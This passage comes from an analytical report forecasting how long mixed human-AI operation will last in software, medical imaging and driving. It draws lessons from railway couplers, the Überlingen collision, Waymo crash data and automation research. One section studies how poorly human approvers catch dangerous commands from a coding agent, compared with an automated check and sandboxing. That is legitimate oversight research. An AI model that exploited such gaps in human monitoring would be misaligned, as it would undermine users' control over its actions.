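The AI did about as well as the two radiologists, and adding one radiologist to it found 15 more cancers, or one for every 3,700 mammograms the radiologist read. Assuming a reading costs $10, each extra cancer cost $37,000 to find, so a health service could reasonably keep the radiologist. The comparison overstates the AI's performance, because doctors discussed every suspicious mammogram before deciding whom to recall. But the screening took place in 2021 and 2022, and a radiologist may find fewer extra cancers with newer systems.

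Rules probably matter more than accuracy in determining how long mixed operation lasts in medical imaging. American law requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, so Congress would have to change the law before AI could read mammograms alone. European radiation rules place each examination under a practitioner's clinical responsibility. Germany requires two doctors to read each screening mammogram. But regulators have made exceptions. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs without a specialist having to interpret them. In 2022 a company obtained European certification for software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself.

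Two kinds of past case apply. The median for machines taking over a paid task is 29 years, and rules kept a third pilot in some cockpits for about 13 years and firemen on diesel locomotives for about 35. Hospitals already store images digitally and can add software without replacing scanners, which justifies a shorter estimate than 29 years. The assumptions are:

- AI's share reaches 10% in 2033, with an 80% range of 2029 to 2045. If chest X-rays and screening mammograms are a quarter of all examinations, AI would have to report 40% of those alone.
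- Going from 10% to 90% then takes 18 years, with an 80% range of 7 to 35.
- The chance that AI's share ever reaches 90% is 75%.

If the mixed phase does end, the central estimate for its end date is 2033 + 18 = 2051. The start could be 4 years earlier and the length 11 years shorter. If the two vary independently, these combine to √(4² + 11²), or about 12 years. In the other direction, the start could be 12 years later and the length 17 years longer, which combine to √(12² + 17²), or about 21 years. The 80% range is therefore 2039 to 2072. Multiplying that 80% by the chance that the mixed phase ends at all gives a 60% chance that it ends between those years. The overall median is about 2058, later than 2051 because it includes the outcomes in which the mixed phase never ends. The range is probably too narrow, since a breakthrough or a scandal could shift both the start and the length in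 the same direction.

### Road vehicles

The unit for roads is a mile driven by a car or light truck in the United States, and AI's share is the fraction of those miles driven without a human driver. Waymo's cars completed about 1.5 million rides in California in September. If the rest of the country adds half as many rides, and each ride takes 10 miles of driving, including empty miles, driverless cars cover about 275 million miles a year at September's rate. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year in cars and light trucks, so the driverless share is about 0.01%.

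Reaching 10% requires a thousandfold increase. Waymo's California miles grew by 18% between the second and third quarters of 2026, an annual rate of 94%. At that rate the share reaches 10% after just over ten years, in about 2037. One quarter is a weak basis for a ten-year trend, particularly a quarter in which rides fell, so the 80% range for the start is 2033 to 2048.

The length then depends on whether people keep their own cars. The data firm S&P Global Mobility counted about 289 million cars and light trucks in 2025, with an average age of 12.8 years, and dealers sold about 16 million new ones. At that rate, replacing the fleet takes 18 years. By the turnover rules given for tractors, the takeover time is 14 years if every car lasts exactly 18 years and 40 years if cars leave the road at random. The average age would be 9 years in the first case and 18 in the second, so the actual 12.8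 is about two fifths of the way between them. The same position between 14 and 40 gives a takeover time of about 25 years, even if every new car became driverless at once.

The history of safety equipment supports forecasting a slow transition. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by American insurers, estimated in 2012 that a new safety feature typically takes about three decades from its introduction to become available on 95% of registered vehicles. The Institute counted a vehicle if its buyer could have ordered the feature, so it takes longer for 95% of vehicles to actually have it.

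Driverless cars' share of miles can grow faster than their share of all cars, because owners drive new cars more. A 2006 study by the US road safety regulator estimated that the average car travels about 14,000 miles in its first year and 9,000 in its fifteenth. If a fifth of all cars were driverless and averaged 14,000 miles a year, while the others averaged 10,000, the driverless cars would cover 26% of the miles.

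Robotaxis make a much bigger difference. If each one drives 60,000 miles a year, five million of them, fewer than 2% of today's fleet, could drive 10% of all miles, and 45 million could drive 90%. Since 45 million is less than three years of current car sales, the slow turnover of private cars would no longer determine how long the transition takes. But most people travel at the same busy times, so a fleet sized for the yearly total would be far too small at rush hour. Robotaxis are also least practical in rural areas, where a car may have to drive a long way to reach its next passenger.

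These two routes match the reference classes found earlier for changes to vehicles on existing roads (12 years) and for machines taking over a paid task (29 years). The forecast treats the routes separately, and its weights and ranges are assumptions.

| Route | Weight | Years from 10% to 90% | Central end date | 80% range for the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people give up their own cars for robotaxis | 30% | 12 | 2049 | 2043 to 2062 |
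| Most people buy driverless cars as old ones wear out | 50% | 28 | 2065 | 2053 to 2082 |
| People still drive over 10% of miles in 2100 | 20% | – | – | – |

The second route takes 28 years because buyers won't all switch at once. By 2064, about 93% of the robotaxi outcomes and 46% of the private-car outcomes have reached 90%. The overall probability is 0.30 × 0.93 + 0.50 × 0.46, or 51%, so the median is about 2064. The mixed phase has a 65% chance of ending between 2046 and 2080, a 10% chance of ending sooner, and a 25% chance of ending later or never. Banning human driving on some roads would bring the date forward, but a political majority for a ban seems unlikely while most voters own cars they drive themselves.

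### Scoring and updating

Most of these end dates are too distant to be useful for scoring forecasts, so a forecaster should also publish predictions about the next two years. The probabilities here follow from the same assumptions, except the probability about scans, which is a judgement.

| By the end of 2028 | Probability | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents complete at least 60% of serving-code tasks unaided (if OpenAI still publishes the figure) | 60% | Move the software median into the 2030s |
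| American regulators let AI issue final reports on some kind of X-ray or scan with no doctor reading it | 30% | Move the start for imaging a year or two later |
| Driverless cars cover at least 0.03% of American miles | 60% | If the share is only 0.02%, move the start for roads to about 2046 |

Lower is better on the squared-error score described earlier. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Three questions are too few to separate skill from luck, so the forecaster needs dozens, written with fixed dates and named sources. The Epoch AI researcher's forecasts are good examples to follow. One gave AI a 10% chance of rebuilding a particular interactive website to a usable standard by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027.

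The measure must also be precise enough to show whether the forecast was right. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviewed a January forecast of the length of software task that the best model would complete half the time by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, up from about five, with a 60% range of 15 to 40. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, more than half of the predicted growth when counted in doublings. Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative. But the 95% interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the tests remain that imprecise, even the year-end result might not show whether the forecast was right.

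The serving-code figure is a more useful sign than the overall average, because the weakest important category determines how long the last part of the transition takes. At half the recent speed, the figure would reach about 67% by October 2028, and at a quarter of the speed only 45%. Spending is a poorer sign, because it can rise when models become more expensive as well as when agents do more work. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that use by the company's researchers has recently been growing at that rate. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount, according to EconoTimes. If that answer approached 100% in later surveys, it would suggest that the company was close to parity.

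In medical imaging, recruitment should fall before employment does, so the number of training places is a useful early indicator. A lasting drop of more than 10% below the 2025 figure would be strong evidence that hospitals expect AI to read the images. For roads, a carmaker selling large numbers of driverless cars to private buyers would move the forecast start earlier, and a fall in car ownership in cities with many robotaxis would make the faster route more likely.

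### Common errors

The forecasts can easily seem more precise than they are because the formulas always produce an exact date. Both fits to OpenAI's figures gave early 2028, but their agreement is weak confirmation because each rests on two data points. Changing the assumed speed of improvement moved the date by seven years.

Another error is to draw a single curve for the whole economy. Under the central assumptions, AI in 2035 would do nearly all of the research work at leading AI companies, about 15% of imaging reports and 2% of driving. The average is 39%, which is far from all three figures. A government that planned retraining around that average would act too late for programmers and decades too early for drivers.

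Forecasters also mistake pilots and approvals for adoption. Robotaxis account for about 15% of ride-hailing orders by value in San Francisco, but that is a small part of the driving in one city. Approval can lead to even less use. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) searched a very large database of American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 for uses of medical AI. They found only about 15,000 claims for AI that detects diabetic eye disease, though tens of millions of Americans have diabetes. This was the first kind of diagnosis that American regulators had let a machine make alone.

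## Dangers when human-run and machine-run units share one system

On the median forecast above, people will drive more than a tenth of American car miles until about 2064. An overlap that long can cause accidents even if human-run and machine-run units would each be fairly safe on their own. Their equipment may be incompatible, people and machines may give conflicting instructions, or drivers and driverless cars may misread each other.

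### Couplers that did not match

For most of the 19th century, American railway workers joined cars with a link and pin. A worker stood between two cars as they came together, guided an iron loop into a socket and dropped a pin through it at the right moment, according to the magazine *Trains*. A worker who mistimed this could lose a hand or be killed. In 1893 this work accounted for 36% of injuries and 16% of deaths on the railways, according to *This Day in Labor History March 2 1893* (2022). The official death rate for brakemen on mixed freight trains was 11.4 per thousand.

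Automatic couplers locked when the cars bumped together, so nobody had to stand between them. But railways constantly exchanged cars, so a new coupler often had to connect to an old one. Manufacturers cut a slot and a hole in the new couplers so they could also take a link and pin. A worker joining a mixed pair still had to step between the cars and connect two fittings of different shapes.

Reports that railways sent to the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator, allow a rough test of whether mixed pairs of cars were more dangerous than old pairs. If cars are paired at random and a share p have automatic couplers, a share 2p(1 − p) of the pairs are mixed.

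| Year to June | Cars and locomotives with automatic couplers | Mixed pairs | Workers injured while coupling | Injuries per 1,000 railway employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | About 25% | 38% | 11,277 | 12.9 |
| 1899 | About 80% | 32% | 6,765 | 7.3 |
| 1901 | About 97% | 6% | 2,768 | 2.6 |

Between 1893 and 1899, the share of car pairs with two link-and-pin couplers fell from 56% to 4%, but the injury rate fell by less than half. The injury rate then fell by almost two thirds in two years, as mixed pairs disappeared. If the three rows are taken at face value, coupling a mixed pair was about 1.7 times as dangerous as coupling two cars with links and pins.

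That estimate is fragile. Railways moved about a quarter more freight per employee in 1899 and 1901 than in 1893. If couplings per employee rose by the same amount, the difference disappears and mixed pairs come out about as dangerous as old ones. Cars also weren't paired at random, since some railways converted much earlier than others. The historian Mark Aldrich has traced the long fall in coupling accidents that followed the change, but the overall decline doesn't show what happened while both couplers were in use. The record doesn't settle whether mixing was worse than the old system, but it suggests that most of the benefit arrived late, because a pair was safe only when both cars had the new coupler. Even with random pairing, converting 80% of cars would make only 64% of pairs fully automatic.

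Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in March 1893. According to Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad*, it covered all lines carrying interstate commerce. Their cars needed couplers that locked on impact and workers could release without going between the cars. The Act also required handholds, a standard coupler height, and enough cars with train brakes for the driver to control the train's speed. Railways had until January 1898 to fit the couplers and brakes, and the regulator later extended the deadline to August 1900.

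Even then, automatic couplers of different designs could fail to lock together. In August 1900 a brakeman named Johnson tried to join a locomotive to a dining car in Utah, but their automatic couplers were incompatible. He went between them with a link and pin and lost a hand. In 1904 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act required couplers that would work automatically with each other. A 1915 ruling confirmed that the purpose was to keep workers out from between the cars. A standard for a shared system therefore has to cover how each unit works with the others, because a unit can pass every test alone and still be dangerous when it has to work with a different one.

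### Two sets of orders at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo plane near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two planes. Both carried TCAS, an automatic system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the crew to climb or descend. The TCAS units on the two planes exchange signals so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

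The German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller orders a descent | – |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders a climb; crew start to descend | TCAS orders a descent; crew obey about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order to descend | – |
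| 21:35:10 | – | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | – | Crew tell the controller they are in a TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders a faster climb | – |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS order was to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's order had come seven seconds before the TCAS order, so the crew were already acting on it. The controller then told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The controller was working alone because a colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years on quiet nights.

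Both aircraft had been cruising at 36,000 feet, and each had descended about 1,100 feet when they collided. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would probably have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The gap would have been larger if the Tupolev had climbed while the Boeing descended. The crews could probably have avoided the collision if both had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS, although BFU found that the controller's order came too late to guarantee the required separation.

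The rules did not make clear whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when their orders conflicted. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* notes that a TCAS guide for pilots called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, so a crew could reasonably think the controller had priority. According to Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, American rules already put TCAS first, but those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, did not address the question. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when a trainee controller in Japan gave an order that conflicted with TCAS and two airliners carrying 677 people missed each other by what Albright puts at 35 feet. Japan asked ICAO to give TCAS priority in its report on the incident, which came out eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

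Since ICAO changed its rules in November 2003, a TCAS order to climb or descend has overridden a controller's instruction. Once a crew reports that it is following such an order, the controller must stop directing the aircraft's climb or descent until the crew reports that the conflict is over. The investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, said the rule is this strict because the designers of TCAS provided only for crews following its orders. If one crew disobeys, the other crew's manoeuvre becomes dangerous too.

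The rule applies only in the last half-minute or so before a possible collision, when TCAS has newer information than the controller and has already coordinated with the other aircraft. Controllers direct traffic the rest of the time. Engineers also made the software better at reversing its orders when a crew flies the wrong way, and this newer version has been compulsory for airliners in Europe since December 2015.

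### Driverless cars among human drivers

Cars have no equivalent of TCAS to coordinate them. Drivers mostly predict what another car will do from how it moves, so a driverless car that brakes where a person would not may surprise the driver behind.

Waymo reports that its driverless cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

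| Crashes with any injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Between vehicles moving sideways | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Secondary, after an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

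Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but would make up about a sixth of the human drivers'. The company's table doesn't separate crashes in which its car hit another from those in which another driver hit its car. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) separates them for an earlier period, 2021 to 2024. The researchers, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, read crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind twice, a rate 91% lower than for human drivers. Other drivers hit them from behind 13 times, a rate 40% lower. With so few crashes, the true rate of being hit could have been anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher than for human drivers.

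Rear-end crashes remain common mainly because Waymo's software controls only one of the two vehicles. Some may happen because the driver behind misread the Waymo, but the figures don't suggest that this makes Waymo's cars more likely to be hit than ordinary cars.

Both comparisons have weaknesses. Waymo raised its estimate of human injury crashes to allow for the 32% that it assumes people never report. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Almost half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Human averages also include drunk and distracted drivers, so beating the average is a lower standard than matching a careful driver. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer points out that Waymo keeps changing its software, so crash figures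 collected over several years cover a mixture of versions.

Neither comparison covers freeways, where Waymo has had more trouble. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day on Interstate 280, another came up behind police cars running a traffic break, in which officers hold back all traffic to clear the road ahead. The Waymo tried to pass them, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

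On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo pointed out that the construction incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and paused its driverless freeway rides in other states too. It had already paused freeway rides once, after similar incidents in May. In June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen incursions, and in late July it began to restore freeway rides, but the department found that the corrections had not worked. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

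In these cases the car misread people. Road crews and police officers improvise with cones, hand signals and the position of their vehicles, and they expect drivers to understand. Human drivers enter closures too, and without their rate on the same freeways, we can't tell whether Waymo's was worse. But Waymo's cars share software, so if one makes a mistake, the next to arrive is likely to repeat it. Three cars entered the same closure on the same day, which fits that pattern.

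### Whether risk peaks in the middle

People often assume that roads will be most dangerous when about half of the cars are driverless. The argument is that the two kinds meet most often at that point. If cars meet at random and a share p is driverless, mixed encounters make up 2p(1 − p) of the total, just as with couplers, and this is highest at 50%. But the average risk also depends on how dangerous each kind of encounter is:

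risk = h(1 − p)² + 2m·p(1 − p) + a·p²

where h is the risk when two human drivers meet, m when a human driver meets a driverless car, and a when two driverless cars meet. If a is lower than h, the average risk rises at first only if m is higher than h. It then peaks at

p = (m − h) / (2m − h − a)

which is always below 50%. The table sets h at 10 and a at 2.

| Risk of a mixed encounter (m) | Share at which risk peaks | Risk at the peak | Risk at a 50% share |
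|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No peak; falls from the start | – | 7.0 |
| 12 | 17% | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 36% | 13.6 | 13.0 |

Mixed encounters have to be much more dangerous than ordinary ones to produce a large peak. Waymo's record is good evidence about m, because driverless cars are so rare that almost every vehicle its cars meet has a human driver. In every category in the earlier table, its cars had fewer injury crashes with other vehicles than human drivers did. So m is probably lower than h for these cars on city streets, and replacing ordinary cars with them should reduce the risk from the start. A worse driverless car, or the same car on a freeway, could have an m above h.

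Simulations don't consistently show danger peaking in the middle either. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts* (2025) found that safety at a simulated roundabout improved as the share of automated cars rose from 20% to 100%. The choice of software had a large effect. At a 50% share, two alternative decision-making methods led to collisions in 29% and 33% of runs, far more than the study's proposed method.

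Contrary to the popular claim, *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) found the fewest safety violations when 40% of cars were automated, 13% fewer than with no automated cars. But the number of violations varied so much between its 20 runs that the small difference between 40% and 60% means little.

*Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) simulated work zones with cars that drive themselves but sometimes hand control back to a person. As the share of these cars grew, near-misses involving a single vehicle became rarer, but those between vehicles increased, and so did the total. The share mattered less than the amount of traffic or the way people took back control. Waymo's cars differ because they never need a passenger to take over, so the result is mainly a reason not to treat all automated cars as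 one kind.

In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested real drivers, whereas most simulations assume that human drivers follow fixed rules. They put 63 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator where automated trucks made up 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the other traffic. As the trucks' share grew, drivers spent less of their following time dangerously close to the vehicle ahead. The portion spent at gaps shorter than 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% at a 20% share to 18.1% at an 80% share.

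The drivers always left longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars, and with more trucks on the road they spent more time behind one. They had not become more cautious in general. This supports the formula's assumption that risk depends on which kinds of vehicle meet, and that people treat each kind the same way as the mix changes. But the experiment had no condition without automated trucks, and its volunteers, recruited through emails to university students, drove for only about eight minutes at a time. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier simulator study in which people driving beside closely spaced trucks began following other vehicles more closely themselves. If that happened on real roads, automated vehicles would make encounters between human drivers more dangerous, an effect the formula leaves out.

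It also leaves out faults that affect many cars at once. A bad software update could stop ten thousand driverless cars in the same hour, and the damage would grow with the number of driverless cars, regardless of the risk in an ordinary encounter. Nobody has yet tested the claim on real roads, because no country has a driverless share near 50%. On current evidence, a peak at 50% is unlikely for cars as safe as Waymo's, but a smaller peak at a lower share is possible for less safe cars.

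### Priority, separation, standards and conversion

Steamships and sailing ships used the same waters for more than a century, and a simple rule helped them avoid each other. Under regulations that Britain and France agreed in 1863 and other countries soon adopted, a steamship had to keep out of the way of a sailing ship, which had to hold its course. This put the duty to move on the ship that could turn in any wind. At night, steamships carried an extra white light at the masthead, so each crew could tell which kind of ship it was meeting. Today's rules still give sailing ships priority, with exceptions for overtaking and for large ships confined to narrow channels.

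A priority rule suits a long mixed phase because nobody has to replace equipment. Regulators could similarly require driverless cars to give way to human drivers whenever it is unclear who should go first. On a busy road, though, a car usually gives way by braking, which can cause a rear-end crash. Human drivers might also learn to push in front of cars they recognise as driverless. The rule at sea limited this problem by giving the sailing ship a duty as well.

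Human-run and machine-run units can be kept apart, as on most driverless metro lines. On roads, separation works badly when driverless vehicles are rare. *Highway Managed Lane Usage and Tolling for Mixed Traffic Flows* (2024) simulated lanes reserved for particular kinds of vehicle and found that reserving lanes caused overcrowding until automated cars were common. That study measured travel time and cost, but the safety benefit is also unproven. The truck experiment compared three layouts that reserved a lane for automated vehicles with one that did not, and detected no effect on following distances or rear-end conflicts. With only 15 to 17 drivers per layout, it could have missed a modest benefit.

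Compulsory standards with a deadline work better when the danger comes from incompatible equipment. No American railway could solve the coupler problem alone, because its cars would still meet other companies' old ones. The law gave every company a reason to convert at about the same time, though the conversion took seven years and an extension of the deadline. In Europe, which had no such law, railways still couple most freight wagons by hand. Road authorities could similarly require crews to publish the location of every closure in a form that any driverless car can read. This would not help with an improvised traffic break unless police cars also sent out a signal.

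Japan avoided most of the mixed period. After years of preparation, its national railway stopped most freight traffic on 17 July 1925 and changed the couplers on the main island's wagons in a single day. This was possible because one organisation owned nearly all the wagons.

Paris also planned its conversions, but kept the trains running. On Metro Line 1, the operator first installed doors along the platform edges, mostly at night, so that passengers could not fall onto the track. Driverless trains began carrying passengers in November 2011 alongside trains that still had drivers, and a new control system tracked both kinds and kept the trains a safe distance apart. The last train with a driver left the line in December 2012, after 13 months of mixed running. Line 4 had 15 months of mixed running, from September 2022 to December 2023. The operator owned the trains, the track and the platforms,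 and could decide when to withdraw each old train.

Nobody has that control over a national road network, where millions of people own the cars and replace them slowly. A city could still convert part of its network as Paris did, for example by setting a date after which only driverless vehicles may use a bus route or an airport road. Elsewhere, safety during the mixed phase will depend mostly on priority rules and common standards, because they are the only remedies discussed here that work while human-driven cars are still on the road.

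## Dangers when people check or back up the machine

A human–AI team can fail even when nothing else on the network goes wrong, because working beside a reliable machine changes what the person does and can do. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. An operator who has not run the plant by hand for months loses fine timing and may make a disturbance worse. A takeover usually happens because something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than normal. The operator also needs a sense of what the plant has been doing. Some operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that sense, but a person who has to take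 over in seconds doesn't have time to do so.

Watching the machine is also hard. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong.

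Bainbridge also worried that automated plants relied on people who had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. That is a serious concern for a long mixed phase. If the mixed phase in medical imaging lasts 18 years, as forecast above, many of the radiologists working at the end will have trained with AI from the start.

### Inattentive checking

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people notice a machine's mistakes. Volunteers steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges did not become complacent in this way. People with other work apparently move their attention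 away from a machine that seems predictable, which is sensible most of the time but means they miss the rare failure.

Programmers who use AI agents are in a similar position. By default, Anthropic's agent Claude Code used to ask for the user's approval before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show whether users catch the dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran an automated check on the same commands.

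| Who blocked the dangerous command | Number of commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the automated check | 137 |
| Automated check only | 800 |
| Tester only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89.0%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, so the testers added almost nothing. If the two checks had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the automated check missed, but they caught only six. Multiplying the two miss rates would therefore overstate the safety of using both. The testers also got worse during a session, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

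Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were not protecting their own files, so they may have been less careful than real users. The published results also omit the share of harmless commands the automated check blocked in this test. But these weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

Users are much more critical of Claude Code's plans than of its commands, and reject 39% of plans. Plans come up less often than commands and cover decisions that the user probably has a view on. One remedy is therefore to ask people about fewer, larger decisions and leave routine screening to software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another remedy, a sandbox, which is an isolated environment where the agent can do little damage. A sandbox takes more work to set up, and each new capability has to be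 configured. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Managers can also measure attention directly. Some airport X-ray machines measure each screener's catch rate by adding fake weapons to images of real bags, then tell the screener afterwards that the weapons were fake. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. Planted test cases avoid this loss of trust if the checkers know that some cases are tests.

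### Loss of skill

The best-known study of skill loss from AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

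Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The doctors may have become less attentive without the software, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed. Busier doctors may also have spent less time on each examination, but the study did not record how long examinations took.

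The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, which would also happen if those clinics' first three months had been unusually good. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so most of the growths that doctors missed were probably less dangerous.

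Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, less than before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues think earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills had already declined. But the figure also fits the simpler explanation that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues told critics that the study was meant to generate hypotheses.

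A later Norwegian trial tested how doctors perform after the software is taken away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
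| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group showed a clear change between the first phase and the last, but the uncertainty for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trials also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it and had time to recover. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. That would be more reassuring for a hospital that plans to give up its software than for one whose software fails without warning.

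Learning with AI might even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had started with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. Skill loss from medical AI is plausible but not yet well established. The evidence from aviation is somewhat stronger. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who get less practice, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots.

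Losing a skill is harmful only if somebody will need it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, argues that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole bowel wall. It recommends that hospitals schedule practice with the AI switched off and separately track doctors' results with and without it. Scans do not have to be read live, so the software could also hide its marks until the radiologist has recorded a first opinion. This would give the radiologist practice on every case without withholding AI from any patient.

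### Late handover

A person whose skills are intact can still take over too late. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. They measured how consistently each outcome rose or fell with the amount of automation, using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. More automation went with better performance while the machine worked (+0.51) and worse performance when it broke down and the person had to take over (−0.34). With more automation, people also tended to know less about what was going on (−0.29).

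The harm seemed greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Among the six experiments that covered this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them measured that performance, so the exact figure means little. It is still reasonable to advise that people who may have to take over keep making at least some of the decisions.

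Most of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict what happens in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. In 2020 they reported that trained operators in realistic simulations of nuclear power plants had not shown the trade-off. Professional training and well-designed control rooms may have protected them. If so, the problem can be avoided by spending money on training and design.

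Results for drivers are also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in ordinary driving.

The slowest drivers matter more here than the average one. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when there was no emergency, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 50 metres in 1.9 seconds and 700 metres in 25.7. A car that gives ten seconds' warning would therefore give many drivers enough time but leave some unprepared.

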